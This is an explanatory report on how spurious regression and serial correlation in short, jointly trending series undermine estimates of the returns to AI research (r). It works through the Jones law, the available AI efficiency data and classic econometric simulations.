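# Spurious regression and serial correlation in short, trending series of AI progress

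## The returns-to-research estimate and the data behind it

A spurious regression is a statistical fit that shows a strong, significant relation between two series that have no influence on each other. Two series that both rise over time easily produce one. Spurious regression often comes with serial correlation, which here means that the error in one year resembles the error in the year before. This makes the fit look more precise than it is. Both problems are old ones in economics, and they matter for AI because researchers want to know how strongly research effort drives improvements in AI software. The data on that question consist mostly of two series that have risen for about a decade.

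Algorithmic efficiency, written A, is the inverse of the compute (the amount of calculation) needed to reach a fixed level of performance. In an example from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the training time needed to match the language model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose 700-fold. Research input, written I, is a measure of the effort behind such gains, such as researchers, papers, chips for experiments or a mix of these. The growth rates g_A and g_I are the yearly changes in the natural logarithms of A and I, so a series that triples in a year has a growth rate of ln 3, about 1.1.

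### Why the threshold is 1

Researchers use the two series to estimate r, the returns to research, which is how many times efficiency eventually doubles for each doubling of research input. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows why r matters with a toy example. One AI researcher, running on a fixed stock of chips, writes one paper a month. Efficiency doubles after two papers, or two months, and the same chips can then run two AI researchers. Suppose the next doubling needs six papers, which two researchers write in three months. If the doubling after that needs 18 papers, four researchers take four and a half months, so progress continues but each doubling takes longer than the last.

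If each doubling instead needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the waits become 2 months, 1.5 months, about 1.1 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 8 months. (Physical limits would break this pattern well before then.) Ideas get harder to find in both versions. Progress speeds up if the papers needed per doubling grow by less than a factor of two, which is how much the workforce grows, and slows down if they grow by more. The value of r is about 0.63 in the slowing version and about 1.7 in the accelerating one.

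The general form of this comes from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 for whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software:

g_A = θ A^(−β) I^λ

Here θ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ measures how strongly current research input affects the rate of progress. With λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. With λ below 1, the rate less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find. With β = 1, a field that has doubled its efficiency progresses half as fast as before with the same research input.

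To get r out of this, take logarithms of both sides and look at how they change over time. The change in log g_A equals λ g_I − β g_A. If efficiency grows at a steady rate, g_A does not change, the expression is zero, and

g_A / g_I = λ/β = r

On a steady path, one can therefore calculate r as the ratio of two growth rates, without knowing λ or β. Off that path the ratio can be misleading, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that it only approximates r even when g_A is roughly constant.

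The threshold at r = 1 comes from assuming that AI systems do all the research and that the number of them a fixed stock of chips can run rises in proportion to A. Then I is proportional to A, and the Jones law becomes g_A = constant × A^(λ−β). If λ exceeds β, so that r exceeds 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, with no further outside input. At r = 1 growth is exponential, and below 1 the growth rate falls. Progress can still be fast when r is below 1. With r = 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month, Forethought gets an improvement of roughly 30 times in a bit under a year.

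The argument so far leaves out compute bottlenecks. Research needs experiments, which need chips, and the argument holds the number of chips fixed. Cunningham and colleagues give a fuller condition, in which r is multiplied by how much research effort rises when AI systems become more capable and by how much capability rises with efficiency. The product must exceed 1. If the two extra terms multiply to 1, the condition reduces to r > 1. If a shortage of chips weakens them, r has to be larger.

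Forethought defines r by doublings of cumulative research, meaning all the work done so far, whereas the ratio above uses the growth of current input. The two definitions give the same r when input has grown exponentially for a long time, because cumulative research and current input then grow at the same rate. In a young field, the results differ. A laboratory with 100, 200 and then 400 staff in successive years has quadrupled its current input, but its cumulative staff-years have gone from 100 to 700, if nothing before the first year counts. The same rise in efficiency then gives an r almost 30 per cent lower on the cumulative definition.

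### Two regressions

A regression fits a straight line through data by minimizing the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. In an invented example, a field's research input doubles every year, so five yearly readings put it at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 doublings above its starting level. Efficiency at the same dates is at 0, 2, 2, 5 and 6 doublings. The fitted line has a slope of 1.5, meaning that it rises by 1.5 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of input.

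The line predicts 0, 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 6, so it misses by 0, 0.5, −1, 0.5 and 0. The squared misses add up to 1.5, and the squared distances of efficiency from its average add up to 24. R² is therefore 1 − 1.5/24, or 0.94, which means the line accounts for 94 per cent of the variation in efficiency.

The standard error, here 0.22, is the amount by which the slope would typically vary if history ran again with new errors of the same size. Dividing the slope by its standard error gives a t-statistic of 6.7, which means the slope is 6.7 standard errors from zero. With five points, a t-statistic beyond about 3.2 in either direction would occur less than one time in twenty if the true slope were zero, and that is the usual threshold for calling a result significant. The t-statistic for the invented field is well above it. But the usual formula for the standard error is correct only if each year's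 error is independent of the others, and in yearly series the errors often aren't independent.

The simplest way to estimate r by regression is to fit a line to log A against log I, which this report calls the "levels regression." The slope is r because, on a steady path, log A rises by r for every unit rise in log I. With two data points, the slope equals g_A/g_I.

Erdil and colleagues set out a more ambitious version. Taking logarithms of the Jones law itself gives

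log g_A = log θ − β log A + λ log I + error

The dependent variable in this growth-rate regression is the speed of progress. The regression estimates β and λ separately, with r as their ratio, so it can be used to test whether λ differs from zero. The levels regression cannot. If λ = 0, efficiency grows for reasons unrelated to the measured research input, but the ratio of growth rates still looks plausible.

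The growth-rate regression requires much more of the data. Its three unknowns need growth rates for at least three periods, and allowing for noise raises that to four, a bare minimum that leaves no data for judging the fit. Each growth rate takes two readings of A. A must also rise in every period, because zero and negative growth rates have no logarithm. The invented field fails this condition because its efficiency did not change between the second and third readings. US productivity also fails it because it fell between 1976 and 1983, which is why Erdil and colleagues used a different method there.

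### Two kinds of trend

Whether a rising series can safely be used in a regression depends partly on what happens after an unexpected change. For example, efficiency might double every year but, by chance, gain an extra half-doubling in year three.

In a random walk with drift, each year's value is last year's value plus a fixed step (the drift) and a random shock. With a drift of 1 and a single shock of 0.5 at the fourth value, the series runs 0, 1, 2, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 and never returns to its old line. A trend-stationary series fluctuates around a fixed line and returns to it, so the same shock gives 0, 1, 2, 3.5, 4, 5. The two are hard to tell apart on a chart of six points, but the difference becomes large over time. If a coin toss adds or subtracts half a doubling every year, the typical distance from the trend after ten years is about 1.6 doublings for the random walk and only 0.5 for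 the trend-stationary series.

AI progress data probably contain both permanent and temporary shocks. A good idea remains available once it is published, which suggests a permanent shock, while a wrong guess about how much compute went into one model distorts only that data point. When Erdil and colleagues model noise in research progress, they mostly build on the continuous-time version of the random walk with drift. For the chess engine Stockfish, they also allow for sudden jumps, because its efficiency rose sharply in 2020 when its developers added a neural network.

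### What the AI series consist of

The table lists the main series used in published estimates of r for AI. In the first three rows, the count refers to separate measurements of efficiency growth.

| Series | Span | Independent observations | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1 | An average doubling time of 9 months for training efficiency. Input: authors of papers tagged with both computer vision and deep learning |
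| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 1 | An average doubling time of 11 months for sample efficiency. Input: authors of papers tagged with reinforcement learning |
| Language models | 2012–2023 | 1 | An average doubling time of about 8 months, from a statistical model fitted across many systems |
| OpenAI staff and compute | 2022–2025 | None for efficiency; at most 3 yearly changes for each input | Growth in headcount and compute, combined into one input measure. Efficiency growth comes from outside estimates |

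Erdil and colleagues took the growth rates for computer vision and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) from earlier papers, and counted authors in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. They acknowledge that another choice of input would change the results and that the data are too scarce to determine which choice is best. The reinforcement-learning row also differs slightly from the rest because it measures sample efficiency, which is how much practice a system needs, and a method can need less practice while using more compute.

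Even the computer vision figure is uncertain. Forethought cites an OpenAI analysis which found that the compute needed to train an image recogniser to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, meaning efficiency doubled every 16 months. For the same growth in research input, a 9-month doubling time gives an r nearly 1.8 times as large as a 16-month doubling time.

The "1" in the third column is the most important entry in the table. With a doubling time of 9 months over ten years, anyone can calculate a value for every year: 0 doublings in 2012, 1.3 in 2013, 2.7 in 2014, and so on up to 13.3 in 2022. These eleven numbers amount to only one observation, because the values for the years in between were interpolated along a straight line, not measured.

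A levels regression on such values will appear to fit very well. Efficiency lies on a straight line by construction, so the only residuals come from fluctuations in the author counts. If those counts also grew at a constant rate, R² would be exactly 1 and the standard error zero. The growth-rate regression fails more obviously. Its left-hand side, the speed of progress, is the same in every year, so the best fit is β = 0 and λ = 0 with no error, which leaves r as zero divided by zero. If input also grew at a constant rate, infinitely many pairs of β and λ would fit equally well.

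Erdil and colleagues avoid this problem by treating each field as a single data point. They say that ordinary fitting methods are hopeless with so little data, and instead start from broad prior assumptions about β and λ, which they update on the one growth figure. However, they cannot tell from a single point whether the Jones law fits the field.

Richer series exist outside machine learning. For the chess engine Stockfish, the same paper uses 255 readings of efficiency from 2013 to 2024 and measures research input by the daily number of tests on the engine's public testing platform. For US productivity, it uses 67 annual values from 1948 to 2014, which give 66 usable changes. A full decade of real annual readings for AI would give ten changes.

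Laboratory data measure research input more directly than paper counts do, but they cover only a few years and have gaps. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that headcount at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year over 2022–2024, and that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Headcount includes people who do no research. Cunningham and colleagues combine staff and compute into one measure by weighting the growth of each input by its share of spending, which assumes that laboratories spend efficiently. Those shares are mostly unknown, and there are no public figures over time for the compute that laboratories use to run AI systems as research assistants. The lack of such figures is becoming more important, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in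 six months. Given these gaps, Cunningham and colleagues assume that research input triples each year.

### How fast efficiency grows

Cunningham and colleagues collect the recent estimates of efficiency for language models. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) covers pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) and a February 2026 newsletter essay by Epoch AI aim to cover the whole training process. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) gives different rates for small and large training runs. The last two columns of the table below are conversions of the yearly gain.

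| Estimate | Covers | Gain per year | g_A | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining | 3x | 1.10 | 7.6 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Whole process | 3.5x | 1.25 | 6.6 months |
| Epoch AI | Whole process | 10x | 2.30 | 3.6 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, small scale | 1.5x | 0.41 | 20.5 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, largest scale | 2.5x | 0.92 | 9.1 months |

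The main estimates run from about 3x to 10x, with Gundlach and colleagues' estimate below that range. All of these are average growth rates, so the newer work has changed the estimated slope without adding yearly observations.

The 10x at the top deserves less weight than its place in a table suggests. It is a best guess by the essay's writer, with an 80 per cent interval from 2x to 50x, and he adds that it might change with "what I had for breakfast that morning". It still matters a good deal for r. With input growth unchanged, going from 3x to 10x multiplies the ratio g_A/g_I by 2.1. (Epoch AI speaks of a several-fold increase, which is more than the formula gives.)

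The lower figures are not very precise either. The doubling time of 8 months for language models originally had a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months, equivalent to gains of about 1.8x to 5.3x a year. An Epoch AI essay reports that a later recalculation on updated data widened that range to between 1.5x and 64x. The same essay lists the estimate by Whitfill and colleagues as 3x and describes it as mostly about pretraining. Cunningham and colleagues list it as 3.5x, but that difference is trivial compared with the width of the intervals.

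The intervals are wide because of how researchers estimate these rates. In one method, they fix a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line through them. Often only a handful of models qualify, and the results can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. Taken at face value, that fivefold gain in a month compounds to 5 to the twelfth power, or about 240 million times, per year.

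The alternative is a statistical model that relates capability to compute and date across many systems at once. It uses more data, but Epoch AI explains that at least one such model assumes efficiency grows exponentially and depends only on time. This implies that every laboratory has equally good software on any given day, which is false, and Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower as a result. The assumption also creates a problem for regressing efficiency on research input, because the model's estimate of efficiency grows at the same rate every year, even if faster growth in research made actual efficiency grow faster.

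Researchers don't observe A directly. They infer it from the improvement in capability that growth in training compute does not explain, much as economists infer productivity from the output that labour and capital do not explain. The inference works if a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the saving can depend on scale. In their experiments, replacing an LSTM, an older design of neural network, with a Transformer, the design behind current language models, saved a factor of 6.3 in compute for a training run of 10^15 operations and a factor of 26 for a run 30 times larger. Measured efficiency can therefore rise when researchers train bigger models using algorithms they already had. An estimate of r that attributes all of that rise to research input counts gains from larger training runs as gains from research.

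## How unrelated trending series come out as strongly related

Even if researchers could measure efficiency and research input without error, regressing one on the other might show a strong relation where none exists. If the series are random walks, the slope is largely random and the usual standard error is far too small. If they follow steady trends, the slope settles on the ratio of their growth rates, a plausible number, whether or not one series influences the other. The distinction matters because the best-known defence against spurious regression works mainly on random walks.

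### Series that wander

In the classic example, the British statistician Udny Yule compared the Church of England's share of all marriages with the death rate for each year from 1866 to 1911 (*Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, 1926). Both fell, and their correlation was 0.95. By the usual test, the odds against getting such a correlation by chance were many millions to one, but Yule thought it was "sheer nonsense".

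The usual test assumes that the 46 yearly values are independent, so that one year's death rate doesn't help predict the next year's. Neither of Yule's two series meets this assumption. The marriage share, for instance, fell for years at a time without a break.

Yule tested how much this matters by running experiments by hand on samples of ten observations, about the length of the AI series. He drew numbered counters from a bag and kept a running total, which is a random walk without drift. Ten draws made one series, and ten more made an unrelated series to pair with it. Across 600 pairs, the average correlation was close to zero, as it should be, but the standard deviation of the correlations was 0.51, compared with 0.32 for series of independent numbers.

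With ten points, a correlation is significant at the 5 per cent level if its size, ignoring sign, is above about 0.63. Yule tallied his results in steps of 0.1, and 32 per cent of the random-walk pairs had correlations beyond 0.6 and 21 per cent beyond 0.7, compared with 6 and 2 per cent for independent numbers. So between a fifth and a third of these unrelated pairs would have counted as significantly correlated, when the expected rate is one in twenty.

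A short stretch of a random walk usually slopes up or down. Each value is the previous one plus a random step, so if the first of ten values is above their average, the next few probably are too, and later ones must be below it. Yule calculated that when the first value is 1 unit above the average, the tenth is typically 0.58 below it. Two unrelated series that both slope therefore correlate strongly, positively if they slope the same way and negatively if they don't.

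Yule found strong correlations far more often when the yearly changes were persistent, so that a rise in one year made a rise in the next more likely. In that case, 58 per cent of the correlations were beyond 0.8 and more than a third were beyond 0.9, although the series were still unrelated. A research field in which hiring booms last for several years may behave more like these series than like a plain random walk.

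The problem became famous among economists half a century later. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, simulated 100 pairs of independent random walks with 50 values each and regressed one walk in each pair on the other. The usual t-test wrongly found a relation about three-quarters of the time. The absolute t-statistic averaged 4.5, when it should have averaged 0.8. To keep false findings to 5 per cent, a researcher would have had to raise the threshold from about 2 to 11.2.

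Adding explanatory variables made the problem worse. In a second set of simulations, Granger and Newbold regressed a random walk on one to five others, all unrelated to it. The rate of false findings rose from 76 per cent with one explanatory variable to 96 per cent with five, and the average R² (adjusted for the number of variables) rose from 0.26 to 0.59. When they used yearly changes instead of levels, the rate was between 2 and 10 per cent, about what one would expect from a 5 per cent test over 100 runs.

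Ferson, Sarkissian and Simin (2002), in *Spurious Regressions in Financial Economics?*, ran simulations that mimicked this set-up and found that the slopes were unbiased but the standard errors were unreliable. If the true slope is zero, the regression error is the dependent variable minus a constant. So if the dependent variable is serially correlated, the error is too, and the usual formula for standard errors assumes that it isn't.

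### Why more data do not help

One might hope that the problem fades as more years of data come in. It gets worse. In a regression with one explanatory variable, the t-statistic depends only on the correlation c between the two series and the number of observations n:

t = c √(n − 2) / √(1 − c²)

For independent numbers, c shrinks towards zero as n grows, which offsets the growing square root, but for random walks c does not shrink. Ernst, Shepp and Wyner proved in *Yule's "Nonsense Correlation" Solved!* that for the continuous-time version of two independent random walks, the standard deviation of the correlation is nearly 0.5, hardly different from what Yule found with ten counters. In their simulation of walks with 10,000 steps, the middle 95 per cent of correlations ran from −0.83 to 0.83. Yule was therefore wrong, in the case of random walks, to expect a nonsense correlation to disappear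 given a much longer record.

Because c stays large while √(n − 2) grows, t grows too. *Understanding spurious regressions in econometrics* (Phillips, 1986) gives the general proof that the t-statistic has no limiting distribution in this setting and diverges in proportion to the square root of the number of observations. Two unrelated random walks are therefore almost certain to show a significant relation if the sample is large enough.

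In *Is the Spurious Regression Problem Spurious?* (2010), Bennett McCallum later ran the same kind of simulation at several series lengths, with 10,000 pairs of random walks at each. The last column of the table gives the false findings from these simulations. The two middle columns follow from the formula above.

| Observations | Correlation needed for significance | t-statistic when c = 0.5 | False findings |
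|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.28 | 4.0 | 67% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 5.7 | 77% |
| 250 | 0.12 | 9.1 | 85% |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 18.2 | 93% |

A correlation of 0.5 is common between two unrelated random walks. With ten observations, it gives a t-statistic of 1.6, which is not significant. The same correlation gives a larger t-statistic with more observations, so short series are safer than long ones in this one respect.

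### Series that rise steadily

Random walks without drift are a poor picture of AI progress, since they are as likely to fall as to rise. Efficiency and research input have both gone up almost all the time. Suppose that each follows its own trend line with independent noise around it:

log A = a + g_A t + e

log I = b + g_I t + u

Here t is the year, a and b are constants, and e and u are noise terms with standard deviations s_e and s_u. Neither equation contains the other series, so research input does not affect efficiency.

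The slope in a regression of log A on log I is their covariance (a measure of how far they move together) divided by the variance of log I. The noise terms are unrelated to each other and to time, so on average they add nothing to the covariance, and all of it comes from the two trends. Write V for the variance of the year numbers, which is (n² − 1)/12 for n consecutive years. Then, approximately,

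slope = g_A g_I V / (g_I² V + s_u²)

R² = [g_A² V / (g_A² V + s_e²)] × [g_I² V / (g_I² V + s_u²)]

V grows with the square of the number of years, while the noise stays the same size, so the noise terms in these formulas become negligible as the record gets longer. The slope tends to g_A/g_I and R² tends to 1.

Suppose we have ten annual observations of efficiency, A, and research input, I. Log A rises by 1.1 a year, so efficiency triples, and log I rises by 0.85, so research input grows about 2.3-fold. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in log A and 0.2 in log I. Both noise figures are illustrative and do not come from AI data. To keep the arithmetic exact, we assume that the noise terms have precisely these standard deviations over the ten years and are uncorrelated with each other and with time.

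| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the years, V | (100 − 1)/12 | 8.25 |
| Covariance of log A and log I | 1.1 × 0.85 × 8.25 | 7.71 |
| Variance of log I | 0.85² × 8.25 + 0.2² | 6.00 |
| Variance of log A | 1.1² × 8.25 + 0.5² | 10.23 |
| Slope | 7.71 / 6.00 | 1.29 |
| R² | 7.71² / (6.00 × 10.23) | 0.97 |
| Standard error | √[(1 − R²)/8 × 10.23/6.00] | 0.081 |
| t-statistic | 1.29 / 0.081 | about 16 |

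Research has no effect in this example, yet the t-statistic is 16, far above the value of about 2.3 needed for significance with ten points. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the slope runs from 1.10 to 1.47, so someone who read the slope as r would conclude with some confidence that r is above the threshold of 1. If research input had tripled every year instead, the slope would have been about 1.0, still with no influence of one series on the other.

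Other draws of the noise would usually give a t-statistic between 12 and 30, so the strong result does not depend on this particular draw. The same calculation would give 4.7 for five years of data, still above the five-point threshold of 3.2, and 48 for twenty years. Doubling the record from ten years to twenty triples the t-statistic, whereas for plain random walks it grows by a factor of about 1.4.

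Across many pairs of driftless random walks, the slope averages zero and is negative as often as positive. Between two rising trends, it is positive and close to the same value every time, and a more accurate standard error would not change that value.

### Random walks with drift

Real series can combine a steady upward push with shocks that never fade. Entorf (1997), in *Random walks with drifts*, analyzed regressions of one random walk with drift on another, unrelated one. Ventosa-Santaulària (2008), in the survey *Spurious Regression*, reports that the t-statistic in this case grows in proportion to the number of observations, not its square root, and that R² tends to 1.

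The drift eventually dominates because it accumulates faster than the shocks. With a drift of 1.1 a year and yearly shocks of 0.5, log A rises by 11 over ten years from drift alone, while the accumulated shocks typically come to 0.5 × √10, or about 1.6. Over forty years the drift contributes 44 and the shocks about 3.2. As the two series get longer, each looks more like a straight line, and the slope from regressing one on the other tends to the ratio of their drifts, just as it does for steady trends.

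The slope therefore approaches the ratio of the growth rates whether or not the shocks in the AI series are permanent, but its uncertainty depends on whether they are.

According to Ventosa-Santaulària, Phillips argued in 1998 that even a regression between independent trending series is a valid representation of the data. One can accept this without reading the regression as causal. A line through log A and log I may summarise quite well how the two moved together over a decade, but it gives no reason to expect that doubling the number of researchers would have changed efficiency.

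### The warning sign and where it fails

The residuals often show that a regression between random walks is spurious. Economists use the Durbin-Watson statistic as a formal test for serial correlation in them. It is the sum of the squared year-to-year changes in the residuals divided by the sum of the squared residuals. Residuals of 1, 1, 1, −1, −1 and −1 change only once, by 2, so the statistic is 4/6, or 0.67. The statistic is roughly 2(1 − φ), where φ is the correlation between one year's error and the next, so it is near 2 when errors are independent and near 0 when each error stays close to the previous one.

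Granger and Newbold complained that economists kept publishing equations with a very high R² and a very low Durbin-Watson statistic. In the worst case they had seen, R² was 0.99 and the Durbin-Watson statistic was 0.093. They concluded that an equation with strongly correlated residuals is misspecified, however well it seems to fit. This led to the rule of thumb that a regression is probably spurious if R² exceeds the Durbin-Watson statistic. The theory for driftless random walks supports the rule, because the Durbin-Watson statistic tends to 0 as the sample grows, while R² does not.

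One of their examples is nearly as short as the AI series. In an earlier study, Sheppard regressed British consumption on the money stock and autonomous expenditure (spending that does not depend on current income) for 1947–1962. In levels, the adjusted R² was 0.99 and the Durbin-Watson statistic was 0.59, so under the rule the regression is possibly spurious. When Sheppard used yearly changes, the adjusted R² fell to −0.03, so the variables explained nothing.

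The rule fails for steady trends with independent noise. The residuals in the ten-observation example combine two independent noise terms, so they are nearly independent of one another and the Durbin-Watson statistic is near 2. R² is 0.97, well below that statistic, so the false relation passes the check.

The rule of thumb may fail with only ten observations, even for random walks with drift. R² cannot exceed 1, so the rule can only give a warning if the Durbin-Watson statistic is below 1. In McCallum's simulations with 50 observations, the statistic was below 1 in 99.5 per cent of regressions between driftless random walks. Over ten years the residuals have less time to wander. When drift dominates, regressing one series on the other is nearly the same as fitting a straight line through time. With ten points, the sum of the squared changes in the residuals then averages about 8.1 times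 the variance of a yearly shock, and the sum of the squared residuals about 6.4 times, so the Durbin-Watson statistic is roughly 1.3, above any possible R². A regression of log A on log I could therefore pass the rule of thumb even though its errors never fade.

Ventosa-Santaulària raises another doubt about the rule. In series with "long memory", shocks fade very slowly, and how fast the Durbin-Watson statistic falls depends on how long the memory is. The rule is therefore not equally reliable for every kind of wandering series.

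### McCallum's objection

McCallum thinks economists have exaggerated the problem of spurious regression. He argues that a researcher with even elementary training would never stop at a regression whose Durbin-Watson statistic is below 1, but would see that the residuals are correlated and estimate the equation again with a correction. He asked how many false findings remain after that second step.

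The usual correction assumes that each error equals φ times the previous error plus a new independent shock. The version that the statisticians Cochrane and Orcutt published in 1949 estimates φ from the residuals, subtracts φ times last year's value from this year's value in both series, runs the regression on the adjusted data, and repeats these steps until the estimates settle. McCallum used a closely related method that estimates φ and the slope together.

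For random walks with 50 observations, the correction cut the rate of false findings from 67 per cent to 8.75 per cent. The corrected rate was 6.6 per cent with 100 observations and 5.3 per cent with 1,000, close to the 5 per cent that the test is designed to give. Results were similar for series that return to their average slowly, where the correction cut the rate from 34 to 6.5 per cent with 50 observations.

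The correction did less well on a random walk with independent noise added. This mixture of permanent and temporary shocks is the case most like AI efficiency. McCallum used a mathematically equivalent form, the integrated moving average, and found that 16.6 per cent of regressions still showed a false relation with 50 observations, and 13.2 per cent did with 1,000. Adding a further term to the error model lowered the rate to 5.1 per cent with 1,000 observations, but only to 13.5 per cent with 50.

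Published replies to McCallum were divided. Ventosa-Santaulària, Vera-Valdés and Martínez-Olmos (2016), in *A comment on ‘Resolving spurious regressions and serially correlated errors’*, list two later papers, by Kolev (2011) and Agiakloglou (2013), that share his view that spurious regression is really a matter of poorly controlled serial correlation. They also cite a direct 2012 reply, which one of them wrote with Berenice Martínez-Rivera, as evidence that McCallum's remedy does not always work.

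Their own paper tests Agiakloglou's two remedies, which are to add last year's value of the dependent variable to the regression or to use yearly changes. Both work reasonably well on simple series but often fail on more complicated ones. When both series had drift and growth rates that persisted from year to year, the rate of false findings with 100 observations was still 36 per cent after adding last year's value and 26 per cent when using changes. When both series had drift and their trends changed direction halfway through, the rates were 100 and 30 per cent respectively.

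Ferson and colleagues studied regressions that predict stock returns, and computed standard errors with a widely used method that allows for serial correlation. They examined a t-statistic and an R² for each of 13 popular predictors, 26 figures in all. Seven of the 26 looked significant by the usual criteria but were no larger than spurious regression could produce.

McCallum is probably right that two long random walks without drift produce an obvious warning, and that a standard correction removes most of the false findings. But he did not simulate series with drift, and on steady trends the correction barely changes the slope. If the noise is independent, φ is about zero and the corrected regression is nearly the same as the original. If φ is larger, subtracting φ times last year's value multiplies the yearly rises in log A and log I, 1.1 and 0.85, by the same factor, 1 − φ. Their ratio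 is still 1.29, so for any φ below 1 the corrected slope tends toward the same number as before.

McCallum's argument allows for this, because he assumes the regression already contains the right variables and says leaving one out may be a serious problem of a different kind. In the steady-trend case, the missing variable is time. Adding a time trend to the regression addresses this directly, but leaves much less variation to learn from.

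McCallum's remedy is also hard to use on ten annual observations. The Cochrane-Orcutt version drops the first year, which leaves nine data points to estimate a constant, a slope and φ. The extra term for noisy random walks would add a fourth unknown. McCallum's smallest sample had 50 observations, and the rate of false findings after correction was already rising as his samples got shorter.

The main obstacle to correcting for serial correlation is that φ is hard to estimate from a short series. For random walks with drift, a Durbin-Watson statistic of 1.3 after ten years corresponds to an estimated φ of about 0.35, when the true value is 1. A correction based on 0.35 would leave most of the serial correlation in place.

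## What a shared trend can and cannot show about returns to research

In the ten-observation example, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research input gives 1.29, even though research had no effect. The same division is still a valid way to measure r if research drives efficiency as the Jones law describes.

### When the ratio of growth rates equals r

Under the Jones law, if research input grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually does too. The yearly change in log g_A is λ g_I − β g_A. When the second term is larger, efficiency growth slows because ideas get harder to find faster than added research can make up for. When the first term is larger, efficiency growth speeds up. It settles where the two terms are equal, and the ratio g_A/g_I is then r.

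Growth approaches its steady rate more slowly when λ is smaller. The gap between the current growth rate and the steady one halves about every 0.69/(λ g_I) years. If research input grows at 0.85 a year, the gap halves about every ten months when λ = 1 and every four years when λ = 0.2.

Suppose that r is 1 and that efficiency starts out growing at twice its steady rate. If λ = 1, the ratio of the average growth rates over ten years is 1.08, which is close enough to r. If λ = 0.2, the ratio is 1.35, and someone who took it for r would misjudge how far the field is above the threshold. Erdil and colleagues derive the general result that the ratio estimates r well when research input keeps rising and λ is large enough, even if growth is not perfectly exponential.

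They use Stockfish to show how the ratio can misestimate r. Its efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and its testing effort by 23 per cent, which gives a ratio of 2.4. Fitting the Jones law to the full series gave an r of about 0.82 and a λ of 0.39. With that λ, the formula above implies that the gap would take nearly eight years to halve, and the record covers only eleven years. The US productivity record covers 66 years, and there the two methods nearly agree. Productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research input by 5.15 per cent, a ratio of 0.27, while the fitted r is about 0.25.

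Cunningham and colleagues defend the ratio for AI by arguing that algorithmic progress has been steady, though they do not expect this to last if AI systems speed up research. There is little evidence that progress has been steady, since most of the AI series consist of a single average growth rate.

### The no-effect baseline fits equally well

If λ = 0, research input has no effect, and the Jones law becomes g_A = θ A^(−β). If β is also 0, efficiency grows at the constant rate θ. Economists call this exogenous growth because its cause lies outside the model.

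The table compares two invented fields. In one, research drives efficiency, with λ = 1.1 and β = 0.85. In the other, efficiency grows by itself at 1.1 a year. Research input grows at 0.85 a year in both until year 10, when hiring stops and input stays level.

| Year | log I in both fields | log A if research drives it | log A if research has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4.25 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
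| 10 | 8.5 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| 15 | 8.5 | 13.0 | 16.5 |

The two fields produce identical data for ten years, so more sophisticated statistics could not tell them apart. The ratio is 1.29 in both, but it measures something about research only in the first. A reader who began 70 per cent confident that research drives efficiency should still be 70 per cent confident after seeing these data, since both accounts predict them equally well.

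The fields separate only after year 10, and by year 15 their efficiency differs by a factor of about 30. Unfortunately, researchers want to know r so they can predict what happens when research input leaves its trend, for example because AI systems start doing the research.

Estimating r on the assumption that the Jones law holds with λ above zero is separate from testing whether the data support the law. With the US productivity data, the estimate can be precise even though there is almost no evidence on whether the law holds. Erdil and colleagues refitted their model to 100 artificially varied versions of the data to see how much the estimates moved. Among the fits with positive λ, r was 0.251 with a standard error of 0.056, which is a good estimate by the standards of this subject and far below 1.

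When Erdil and colleagues kept all the fits, the standard error of r was 17.4, and they note that in theory it is infinite. This is because r is the ratio of λ to β, and it can take almost any value when the data allow both to be close to zero. A few of the fits had a negative λ, which would mean that adding researchers slows progress. Excluding those fits is sensible, but the reason for doing so does not come from the data. A formal test also did not reject λ = 0, and they conclude that anyone who thinks growth in the number of researchers drove US productivity "must believe it for independent reasons".

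### Why λ and β are hard to separate

To estimate λ with the growth-rate regression, one would ideally compare years with similar efficiency but different research input. When both series rise together, there are almost no such years, a problem called collinearity.

If log A and log I have correlation ρ, a linear regression of log I on log A explains a share ρ² of the variation in log I and leaves a share 1 − ρ² unexplained. Only the unexplained variation helps separate the effect of more research from the effect of ideas getting harder to find. Erdil and colleagues therefore give the rule of thumb that the effective sample size for estimating β and λ separately is the actual sample size multiplied by 1 − ρ².

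| | US productivity | Ten AI observations |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, ρ | 0.974 | 0.98 (assumed) |
| Leftover share, 1 − ρ² | 0.051 | 0.040 |
| Actual sample size | 67 | 10 |
| Effective sample size | about 3 | about 0.4 |
| Standard errors multiplied by | 4.4 | 5.0 |

For this purpose, sixty-seven years of US data give an effective sample size of about three, and the regression has three unknowns. The assumed correlation of ρ = 0.98 is not extreme for AI, since the ten-observation example in the previous section has an R² of 0.97, or ρ = 0.984. At ρ = 0.98, reaching an effective sample size of four would take about a century of annual data.

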